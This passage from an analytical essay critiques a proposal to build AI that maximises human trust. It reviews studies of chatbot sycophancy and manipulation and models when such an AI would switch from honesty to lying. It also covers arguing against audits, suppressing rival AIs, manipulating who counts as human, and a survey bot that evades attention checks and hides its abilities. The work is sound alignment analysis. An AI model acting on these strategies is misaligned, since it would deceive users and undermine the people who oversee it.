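The testing before the release is more instructive for the trust proposal. OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The company judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive signals from users. Kirchner and von Wendt had hoped that a combination of indicators would be harder to game than a single survey. In this case, several indicators of approval apparently missed the same fault, and the useful warning came from the expert testers.

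### Flattery raises trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) provides the most direct evidence that sycophancy affects trust as well as ratings. It first measures how often 11 models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. In an example that The Decoder reproduces, someone asks whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said the lack of bins meant people should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

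On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though this could mean either a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. For general advice questions, the human rate was 39% and the reported excess was 48%. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which suggests percentage points. The models' rate would then be about 87%, rather than the 58% that a relative increase would give.

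Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts in which the community had condemned the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models were also given statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. When their replies explicitly affirmed or rejected the act, they affirmed it 47% of the time. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies did either, so outright endorsement was much rarer than 47% may suggest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be different for later models.

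The age of the models matters less in the experiments on people, which test how people react to flattery. Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum, read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of sycophancy on two ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

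| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

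Sycophancy also raised performance trust (trust in the system's ability) by 6 to 8% and moral trust by 6 to 9%. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher. If the forum's verdict was right in the imagined conflicts, participants trusted the system more when its advice was worse, so $W$ would be negative on the interventionist test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

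Friendliness does not seem to be the cause, since a warm tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labelling a reply as AI-written reduced trust in it, but sycophancy swayed readers just as much with the label as without it. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

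These increases in trust are modest and come from one short encounter. There was no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The comparison was with an AI that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from criticism lowering trust rather than flattery raising it. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right in the original quarrel, so greater confidence wasn't necessarily a mistake.

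Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the paper in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which *Science* printed in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal link and called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preference, but questioned the human baseline. Meng argued that popular online comments may not capture how people deal with each other in real life, where they are often sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that less sycophancy might make AI seem less empathetic and harder to use.

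Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single baseline is ideal, because people use the same system as an adviser, editor and assistant. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as a neutral outsider. Their findings were similar when online workers did the judging. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers.

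Designers who wanted to subtract sycophancy from a trust score would have to settle this dispute. Sycophancy is affirmation beyond what is warranted, so they would need to decide how much is warranted, and a good friend and a good judge would probably give different amounts.

### Three weeks with a flatterer

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Both were GPT-4o with different instructions. The five studies included 3,075 people, and three of the studies led up to a longer trial.

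In the first study, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, the sycophantic AI nevertheless provided both better than the neutral one did, though it was no better at practical advice. In the third, after one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and they felt less need to discuss it further.

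For the trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also a little less satisfied with its real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people.

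Satisfaction likely dropped because people compared other humans with their AI. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by their AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. An AI built to be people's preferred adviser can therefore move closer to that goal without giving better advice, by making human company seem less rewarding.

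In the last study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic AI. They were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI cited objectivity more often. The study didn't measure trust, but this preference looks more like affective trust than cognitive trust.

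### Whether long-term trust would be different

A defender of the trust proposal can object that nobody trained these systems on long-term trust. They learned from ratings of single answers or short conversations, or followed instructions to agree, so they show only what short-term approval produces. Kirchner and von Wendt proposed maximising the sum of trust over time, so a lie that will reduce trust next year already counts against the AI.

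OpenAI's first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this objection. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Williams and colleagues also list short-sightedness among the reasons user feedback is exploitable. A chatbot that lies about a booking will lose the traveller's trust at the airport, and an objective that took account of that loss would discourage the lie.

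Much flattery is never discovered in this way. Cheng and colleagues point out that affirmation of someone's conduct is harder to check against any external truth than agreement with a factual claim. Suppose a man quarrels with his sister, and a chatbot assures him that he has nothing to apologise for. A year later they no longer speak. He may conclude that she was impossible all along, and value the chatbot more for having taken his side. He never finds out what better advice would have led to, just as the player in the card game never saw the cards when his robot misled him only about those that stayed face down.

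The three-week trial is the best evidence so far on the effects of repeated conversations. Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI over the sessions, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, even though the AI remembered nothing between conversations. This is some evidence that people don't quickly tire of flattery. But other measures, such as mood after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly, and the shift towards the AI as an adviser appeared early and then persisted. Ibrahim and colleagues also paid participants a bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so the trial can't show whether people would have stopped using the AI without that incentive. Three weeks is also a short time for people to find out that an adviser has been bad for their friendships.

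Williams and colleagues tried a more direct approach, training models over longer conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve, but their experiment doesn't support either side of this dispute.

A longer horizon also gives the AI more time to change the people who will judge it. Kirk and colleagues note that alignment research has often treated human preferences as fixed, whereas a sustained relationship with an AI can shape both what users want and how they judge whether they are getting it. They describe a conflict between a person's present and future selves, in which an AI can either satisfy what its user wants now or challenge the user for the sake of later benefit. Challenging the user seems the better way to earn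 long-term trust, because people may eventually be grateful for it. But someone who has spent years with an agreeable companion may have lost all patience with criticism, and will trust the companion at least as much. An objective that adds up trust over time rewards both results fully, so which one the AI pursues would depend on how easily it can bring each about and how likely the user is to learn what it has been doing.

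## Whether honesty wins over time

Kirchner and von Wendt expected that people would usually discover an AI's lies eventually, and thought that people lose trust much faster than they gain it. If they were right on both points, an AI built to maximise trust over many years should be honest, even though lying would win trust sooner.

### Why a trust-maximiser might stay honest

They compared trust to a tree, which grows slowly but can be cut down in minutes. One exposed lie can destroy trust that took years to build, and the time eventually comes when a false promise should have been kept. An honest AI can stay honest indefinitely, and people have more reason to trust it as its record grows.

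People who lie to gain trust usually want it as a means to something else. Once a fraudster has the money, he loses nothing he cares about when the victim finds out. A trust-maximiser has no goal beyond trust, so exposure always matters to it.

The scale on which an AI operates strengthens the argument. Suppose an AI tells 1,000 unrelated lies, each with a one in 10,000 chance of coming out in any given year. The chance that at least one comes out is about 10% in the first year and 86% within 20 years. The AI would also need to cooperate with institutions and other AIs that have their own ways of checking what it tells them. Kirchner and von Wendt quoted the old saying that you can't fool all the people all the time. (A flatterer who tells each user something different and uncheckable runs much less risk, because no single discovery need reach the others.)

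*A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) studies a similar incentive in firms. A firm's costs vary, and it tells each new customer whether it will supply high quality this time. If customers see even a small chance that the firm always tells the truth, under some conditions the firm does at least as well on average as it would if it could commit in advance. It doesn't have to supply high quality every time, as long as it admits when it won't.

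### A simple model

Kirchner and von Wendt listed several factors that the outcome depends on, including how quickly honesty earns trust, how likely people are to discover a lie, and how heavily the AI discounts later trust. They didn't combine these into a formula, but the illustrative model below does, using invented numbers.

Let trust run from 0 to 1. An honest AI starts with none and approaches a ceiling $H$ at speed $k$, so its trust after $t$ years is $H(1-e^{-kt})$. A deceptive AI has trust $D$ from the start, keeps it until people discover the deception, and then has none ever again. Discovery has a constant yearly rate $q$, so the chance that the lies are still hidden after $t$ years is $e^{-qt}$. The discount rate is $r$, so trust in $t$ years' time counts $e^{-rt}$ times as much as trust today. The expected totals are

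$$\text{honest: } \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}H(1-e^{-kt})\,dt=\frac{Hk}{r(r+k)},\qquad \text{deceptive: } \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}De^{-qt}\,dt=\frac{D}{r+q}.$$

Let $H=0.8$, $D=0.9$ and $k=0.5$, so that the honest AI gets about 40% of the way to its ceiling in the first year. With $r=0.05$, trust in 14 years' time counts half as much as trust today, and the honest total is 14.5. Deception beats this only if $q$ is below about 0.012, meaning the lies stay hidden for more than about 84 years on average. A patient AI should therefore be honest unless it can hide its lies for that long.

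If only the AI's discount rate changes, to $r=0.5$, trust about 17 months from now counts half as much as trust today. Deception then wins whenever $q$ is below about 0.63, which means the lies need to last only about 19 months on average.

An impatient AI may lie even if lying can't earn it more trust than honesty eventually would. If $D$ equals $H$, deception still wins when $q$ is below $r^2/k$, but only because it works immediately. This threshold is 0.005 for the patient AI and 0.5 for the impatient one.

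So the argument for honesty depends heavily on the discount rate, which the essay leaves open. Designers can't simply set it close to zero, because the trust of future generations might then outweigh that of everyone alive today.

### When an honest AI would switch

An AI that has been honest for a long time has already reached its ceiling, so continued honesty is worth $H/r$. Suppose that it can raise its trust to $D$ at once by starting to lie. It gains by switching if $D/(r+q)$ is greater than $H/r$, which simplifies to

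$$q<r\left(\frac{D}{H}-1\right).$$

| Discount rate | A new AI lies if $q$ is below | An established honest AI switches if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.063 |

The established AI has less to gain from lying because it has already got through its slow start. This partly supports Kirchner and von Wendt's view that honesty becomes a stronger strategy the longer an AI keeps it up.

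However, $q$ may change. Kirchner and von Wendt pointed out that honesty takes no particular skill, while deception gets easier as an AI becomes more capable. They imagined an AI whose lies people could no more detect than a dog can understand its master's tricks. They thought the AI would have to be honest for some time before it became that capable, and that it was unclear what would then make it switch to deception. One reader replied that it would switch once it could confidently game whatever measured trust. Von Wendt conceded that it might have an incentive to do so if deception became the more effective strategy.

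The inequality gives the missing motive for lying. If $D$ is greater than $H$, lying is worthwhile when the discovery rate is low enough. The same goal can therefore produce honesty now and lies later, so years of honest behaviour are weak evidence about what the AI will do in the future.

If $q$ is constant and above zero, a patient enough AI always prefers honesty, because its lies eventually come out. But if the AI gets better at hiding them fast enough, they may never come out. Even an AI that didn't discount the future at all would then lie if its chance of *ever* getting caught were below $1-H/D$, or about 11% here. For example, if $q$ starts at 0.05 and halves every year, that chance is about 7%, so the AI would lie.

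An AI that foresaw all this could start preparing while it was still honest. With $r=0.05$, permanent honesty from the ceiling is worth 16, and lies that nobody can ever discover are worth 18. An AI that has not yet lied can therefore gain up to 2 by making discovery harder. It might, for instance, argue against outside audits using only true statements about their cost.

An established AI would have no reason to switch to deception if honesty could earn it at least as much trust. Kirchner and von Wendt hoped that an honest AI might bring its trust ceiling close to 100%. That may be possible for some kinds of trust. But in the sycophancy experiments, people trusted a flattering chatbot more than a critical one, and an honest adviser will sometimes have to be critical.

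Thresholds this low are also hard for the AI to check. Nobody can learn from experience whether a new kind of lie would stay hidden for 100 years or 200. An overconfident AI might switch to lying too early and lose everyone's trust, which would be bad by its own standard and possibly worse for the people it had lied to.

### An AI that learns the wrong lesson early

The model assumes that the AI correctly works out the best long-run strategy. One reader of the essay worried that a real system might settle on a bad one. It could win trust quickly by lying, then kill everyone before they could discover the lies or lose trust in it.

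Von Wendt answered that the goal counts total trust over time, and that dead people add nothing to the total, so the AI would try to keep people alive. This works for a sum but may not work for an indicator such as the percentage of people who follow the AI's advice. With nobody left, that percentage is zero divided by zero, and the reader observed that the result would depend on how the programmer had told the computer to handle that case.

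The reader also argued that an imperfect learner could get stuck in such a strategy even without discounting. Game-playing programs sometimes do something similar by pausing a game indefinitely. Von Wendt agreed that this was "absolutely possible" and tricky to avoid.

A less dramatic version seems more likely. Suppose $r$ is 0.05 and people discover the deception at a rate of 0.2 a year. Over the whole future, an honest AI earns 14.5 and a deceptive one earns 3.6, but the deceptive one is ahead for the first six years. A system trained on shorter trials would learn that lying works. Designers could simulate longer periods, but the AI would then learn from the reactions of simulated people, who might be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

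### What a discovered lie costs

In the model, discovery permanently destroys all trust. Real people seem less severe, though there is decent evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Slovic (1993) called this the *asymmetry principle* in his work on nuclear power, *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. He found that negative events reduced people's stated trust much more than positive events increased it.

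Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But most of the British public was already sceptical of such food, which seemed to explain much of the result. People with firm views, for or against, interpreted events to fit them. Bad news had a clearly larger effect than good news only among people in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad.

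These findings support the reader who objected that followers usually forgive a leader who lies. Von Wendt thought that such followers would feel betrayed if the leader acted against their interests, even if he had never lied about it. But in that case the leader loses their trust because he harmed them, and he would lose little of it by telling a lie that suits them. An AI that had first made people into firm supporters could lie to them more often without losing much of their trust.

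The best evidence for the essay's view is *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), which separated the effect of lying from that of behaving badly. Its 262 participants played seven rounds of the trust game, each time deciding whether to keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would receive triple the amount. The experimenters secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a false promise that the partner would return $12.

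In the second round, the false promise raised the share of people who passed the money by 35 percentage points, even though they had just seen the partner break the same promise. But by the sixth round, the lies had lowered the share by 36 points, and Schweitzer and colleagues estimated a long-run loss of 37 points. These comparisons are between people who received no further messages. When the partner had behaved just as badly without lying, a run of good behaviour restored trust.

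Lying also made a later attempt to restore trust less effective. Before the third round, some participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9. The promise raised passing in that round by 58 points when there had been no earlier lies, but the effect was 51 points smaller when there had been. An apology made no significant difference in either case.

This is good evidence that a lie does more lasting damage than the bad behaviour alone. But the participants were mostly students playing anonymously, and the long-run figure is extrapolated from a few rounds. Participants also learned what their partner would have returned even when they kept their money, which made trust easier to recover. In ordinary life, someone who stops dealing with a liar may never learn that the liar has reformed.

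Research on robots also suggests that trust is hard to repair after repeated violations. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler attempt at repair does. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which no repair strategy restored trust to its original level, though the robot kept failing, which gave people little time to recover.

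*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot is manipulating them. The 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. After its third reply, about half began to see labels identifying its manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Afterwards, average trust in its good intentions was 5.02 out of 7 without the labels and 3.51 with them. Intention to rely on its advice differed less, at 4.24 without the labels and 3.23 with them.

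At the end, the researchers told everyone the chatbot's goal. Among people who hadn't seen the labels, intended reliance fell only from 4.24 to 3.63, so the chatbot kept most of its influence. Continuing to rely on it wasn't necessarily foolish, since some of its advice may have been sensible.

To include forgiveness in the model, let trust fall to $R$ after discovery instead of to zero. An established honest AI then switches if

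$$q<\frac{r(D-H)}{H-R},$$

provided that $R$ is below $H$. Counting a rating of 1 as no trust, people who saw the labels had about 62% as much trust in the chatbot's intentions as people who didn't. If exposure left the same fraction of $D$, then $R$ would be 0.56, and with $r=0.05$ the switching threshold would rise from 0.006 to about 0.021. Intended reliance kept about 81% of its level after the researchers' explanation, which would put the threshold at about 0.07. So an AI that gets credit for reliance can afford to be caught roughly every 14 years. These conversions are crude, since they treat ratings from just after one conversation as permanent, but they show how much the choice of indicator matters.

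### How often people find out

The argument for honesty also depends on people discovering dishonesty reasonably often. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on this. In the experiments, people answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with a chatbot, and could then change their answers. The researchers told some chatbots to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

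When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful chatbot 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. People apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which chatbot was misleading them. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on real advice is often late, ambiguous or missing.

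Even with feedback, people were poor at working out why a chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, participants found it nearly as plausible that the unhelpful chatbot had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). People in the money-passing experiment forgave bad behaviour much more readily than lies, so an AI that could pass off its lies as honest mistakes might avoid most of the penalty for lying.

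Reliance on the chatbots was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw errors, so trust in AI may not be slow to gain. This helps the case for honesty. If an honest AI starts with as much trust as it can earn, deception has no early advantage, and a new AI has the same threshold as an established one. With $r=0.05$, the new AI's threshold halves from 0.012 to 0.006.

Suspicion doesn't always lead to discovery, either. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a study of romance scams in which people chatted for seven days with two partners, one of them an AI posing as a human. They came to trust the AI more than the human. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers, but believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. Twenty of 22 people picked out the AI, but only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI.

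Automatic detectors might spot manipulation better than people do, but they don't yet. Smith and colleagues labelled the manipulative chatbot's replies using its own plans, because they couldn't reliably identify its tactics from the text. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same replies, and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs.

Poor detection also gives a reason to mix honesty with lies, which the simple model doesn't allow. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), a seller builds up a credibility score that falls only when people detect a lie. The seller can do better by lying some of the time than by always or never lying. With the paper's example values, this advantage is zero if people detect every lie, 0.17 sales per period if they detect 20% of lies, and 0.43 if they detect 2%. A trust-maximiser in this position would lie only where people couldn't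 check.

More frequent detection can reverse this. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (2021) analyses a game in which a player reports a figure each round and incurs a penalty for inconsistent reports. When the chance of exposure in each round is above one half and the penalty is large enough, the best strategy is to stay honest to the end. Otherwise, for penalty rates just above 1, the best strategy is to lie until caught. With a 60% chance of exposure, honesty requires a penalty rate of 2.33 over two rounds but only 1.67 over ten. A long relationship does favour honesty here, as Kirchner and von Wendt argued, but the game assumes far better detection than the chatbot experiments found.

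### A dishonest rival

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI has no competitors. Kirchner and von Wendt admitted that an honest AI might lose a race against an equally powerful dishonest one, because lies win trust faster. In the model with $q=0.2$, an honest AI has a trust level of 0.31 after one year, while a deceptive rival averages 0.74. The honest AI takes the lead only after about two years and five months. By then the rival may have used people's trust to gain computing power and influence, which it could use to hold the honest AI back. It might also accuse the honest AI of lying.

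Exposing a manipulative rival could also hurt the honest AI. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people became more suspicious of AI assistants in general after learning about the manipulative chatbot. Among those who hadn't seen the labels, agreement that AI assistants are honest about their aims fell from 5.03 to 4.52 out of 7.

These dangers give an honest trust-maximiser a reason to suppress deceptive AIs, and so perhaps to become the "benevolent dictator" that Kirchner and von Wendt accepted. In the discussion, von Wendt went further, saying he could see no stable future in which AGI exists, humanity is still alive and the AGI is not a dictator or a god. He argued that AIs able to improve themselves would grow exponentially, as would the differences between them, so one would soon dominate. This doesn't quite follow. If two AIs both double in ability every year, the gap between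 them also doubles, but the ratio of their abilities stays the same. One AI's relative lead grows only if it improves at a faster rate than the other, which may or may not happen.

The dictator outcome also weakens the argument for honesty. Rival AIs, independent courts and a free press are among those most likely to expose an AI's lies, and an AI dictator could control or abolish all of them. It would also no longer need other AIs to cooperate with it. So $q$ would fall just when the AI had become too powerful to punish. Lying could then become the better way to keep people's trust, even for an AI that had been honest throughout its rise and whose goal had not changed.

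## Who counts as human, and how their trust is added up

Even an honest AI has to know whose trust to count. Kirchner and von Wendt's proposed goal refers to the total trust of "human adults", so the AI's designers would need a test for being human, a test for being an adult, and a rule for combining many people's trust into one number.

People rarely disagree about who is human, partly because so few borderline cases exist today, so a test for being human may seem unnecessary. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*, an essay about definitions and AI, describes an abstract space in which similar things lie close together and a definition is a boundary through the space. A boundary that separates humans very well from everything else that exists can still separate them very badly from everything that could exist. A more powerful AI can make more new things, and some of them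 may fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

### Genes, bodies and minds

The simplest genetic test would count every distinct human genome as one person. Identical twins would count as one person, because they grew from the same fertilised egg. A *chimera*, someone whose body contains cells from two different embryos, would count as two. A *molar pregnancy*, in which a faulty fertilisation produces a mass of abnormal tissue in the womb, would also count as a person, because the tissue has its own human genome.

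Counting separate living things with human DNA would fix the problem with twins, but it would also count cell cultures. Laboratories still grow cells from the tumour that killed Henrietta Lacks in 1951. This loose definition of "human" would do much more damage if the definition of trust were loose too. Under a strict definition of trust, a dish of cells would add nothing to the total, because cells can't trust anyone. But if the designers had defined trust as pressing a button marked "yes", the AI could wire human nerve cells to millions of buttons.

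The designers could add ancestry to the test, counting everyone who is genetically human when the AI starts, plus any descendants they have naturally. In the discussion below *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*, one reader suggested that definitions based on origins would resist tampering, because nobody can change the past. But an AI can still make new things whose origins lie partly in humans, such as tiny smiling faces modelled on real ones. "Natural" is hard to define too, because a strict reading excludes babies conceived by IVF and a loose one includes clones the AI grows in a factory. The designers would also have to rule out interference with the descendants, including by methods nobody has invented yet.

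Tests based on the body have similar problems. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* considers an AI that wants to make humans happy and defines humans as featherless bipeds with broad, flat nails. Nearly everything that fits this description today is human, but the AI could build tiny toy robots that also fit it, with painted smiles and some happiness hormones around their processors. A trust-maximiser could use the same robots and add oxytocin. Defining a human as a certain collection of cells is no safer, since the AI could assemble those cells into something that isn't human.

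An AI could also change which categories seem natural. To make Abraham Lincoln count as a bird, the essay suggests creating so many bird-human hybrids that "bird-human" becomes an obvious category, and then making the other mammals more like lizards. A trust-maximiser might do this more gently, and without needing to lie about it, by creating a long series of beings between people and machines until most people thought it arbitrary to exclude any of them from the category "human".

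A mental test might count as human anything that can reason, use language and form attitudes towards others. This would include a *brain emulation*, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's mind. Nobody has built one of a human, but there would be a good case for counting one that thought and felt as the original person had. However, the AI could then make a million copies of its most devoted user. If the designers excluded emulations to prevent this, the AI would have no reason to treat even the most humanlike emulation well.

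A test based only on mental abilities would also exclude people with severe brain damage. It might include the AI itself, since the AI can reason and talk, and then its presumably high trust in itself would count towards the total.

### Legal status

If designers count only the people the law recognises, governments decide who counts. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that states can refuse or withdraw someone's legal identity, which blocks their access to rights without making them less of a person. An AI with influence over governments could therefore raise its average trust by getting a distrustful minority's legal identity withdrawn.

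The law also recognises persons who aren't human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and hear a case against it when its owners are out of reach. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has been a legal person since 2017, partly because local Māori regard it as an ancestor. In the same year, the European Parliament suggested an "electronic personality" for AI. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), more recent reports and declarations have moved away from that idea and warn against treating AI as if it were human. But if a legislature revived it, a trust-maximiser that counted the trust of legal persons could register its own copies as persons.

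Restricting the count to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, would exclude ships, rivers and companies. But it wouldn't settle every case, because people disagree about when a human being becomes a person. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* mentions foetuses and brain-dead people as marginal cases. It also argues that an AI could one day deserve recognition as a natural person, on criteria unrelated to birth or conception. Counting the AI's trust might then be correct, even though it would look the same as the loophole the designers had tried to close.

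Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for practical reasons, and they think it is a mistake to look for its essence. They propose splitting the bundle up, so that an AI could, for instance, be liable to punishment without having a vote. This seems helpful for the trust proposal, because its designers only need to know whose trust should count, and they could answer that without deciding whether an embryo or an emulation has a right to life. However, if a community confers the status, an AI that is very good at persuading communities can influence who gets it.

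### A list of names

The designers could avoid defining "human" by listing everyone alive on the day the AI starts. The AI then couldn't gain anything by creating people, and no future parliament could add a river to the list by making it a legal person.

The AI would still have to recognise the same people later. If it used DNA, a person's identical twin, clone, cultured skin cells or amputated limb would also match. Fingerprints and irises are easier to tell apart, but a capable AI could forge the scans. Memory and personality are closer to what most people mean by being the same person, but they change over a lifetime, and an emulation of someone's brain would have them too.

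A rough method of recognising individuals may be good enough for many purposes. A capable AI would need one anyway to deal with people, and misidentifying someone seems less dangerous than being wrong about what people are like. But a trust-maximiser would look for cases where the method erred in its favour.

A fixed list of people also excludes everyone born after it is made. The AI would have a reason to treat a child born the next day well only because her parents and other people on the list cared about her. After about 120 years everybody on the list would be dead unless the AI had found a way to keep them alive, and it would have a strong reason to do so whether or not they enjoyed living that long.

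None of these tests excludes people whom the AI has altered to be more trusting. Someone with slightly different brain chemistry still has human genes, a human body and mind, a passport and a place on the list. The essay rules out trust that comes from drugs or psychological pressure, but an AI that edited embryos would not be pressuring anyone who already existed, and the children would grow up to trust it sincerely without drugs or threats. If a trusting disposition is partly heritable, the AI could achieve the same result more slowly without editing genes, by paying for childcare in the families that already trusted it most to encourage them to have more children.

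### Clear-minded adults

*Trust-maximizing AGI* counts only the trust of clear-minded adults. This would stop the AI from collecting trust from toddlers, who trust almost anyone who is nice to them, or from people it had drugged.

The essay's restriction would also leave out many of the people who depend on an AI most. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) gives the example of a domestic robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Only the two parents would clearly count. Most parents would stop trusting a robot that hurt their toddler, so the child would have some indirect protection. The grandparent would have less protection if the parents were often out, and a patient with dementia who had no visitors would have none. Counting everybody equally, including small children, doesn't work well either,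 because the AI could then score very well by giving children sweets.

The larger problem is who decides that a mind is clear. If the score is the *average* trust of everyone who qualifies, the AI raises its score whenever a sceptic fails the test. Kirchner and von Wendt don't discuss this, but the incentive follows from the definition. The AI could say that people who distrust it despite all the evidence are irrational, people who haven't read its very long safety report are uninformed, and people who listen to its critics are under psychological pressure. An honest AI might believe this. If it knew it was trustworthy, it would regard distrust as an error, and errors are some evidence that a person isn't thinking clearly.

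Human institutions have done the same thing. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a preoccupation with reforming society.

The restriction could also reward the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Because drugged people don't count, the AI can remove a sceptic from the average by drugging him. The essay says that an honest strategy rules this out, but nothing in the goal stops a dishonest AI from doing it.

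If the score is a *total*, and trust can't fall below zero, the incentive is reversed. Removing a sceptic gains nothing, and anyone who trusts the AI even a little adds to the score, so the AI would score highest if the test were lax enough to count people who were drunk, confused or 14 years old. It would help if an independent body decided who qualifies without knowing how much each person trusts the AI, and if nobody could lose that status without an equally independent review. But the AI might still influence that body, and some people do lose the capacity to decide because of dementia.

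### Counting people today

A definition of "human" only helps if someone can check who meets it. Researchers who run online surveys already have trouble telling whether a person is answering. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *PNAS*) describes a program that fills in surveys by itself, mostly using OpenAI's o4-mini model. Westwood gave the program an invented identity, including an age, an income and a home state, and it stored its earlier answers to stay consistent. It moved the mouse as a person would, and made and corrected typing mistakes.

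Survey companies use attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them properly should get right. The program passed them in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the program always typed 17. It also hid its abilities, declining 97.7% of the time when asked to do things few people can do, such as writing code in the old programming language Fortran.

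Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the race was very close. If 1,600 real people reported an average trust of 0.50, adding 52 fake people with complete trust would raise the average only to about 0.52. But an AI that maximised total trust would gain a full point from every fake person, and could keep adding them.

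Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, a pool of participants whom a company tracks over time. These companies check devices, keep long records of each participant's behaviour and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. A fake respondent would need a credible history and would have to pass all these checks, and Westwood didn't test whether it could. He also withheld his code, so others can't reproduce the result. Westwood thought that polls which contact people by random dialling or by address were probably immune.

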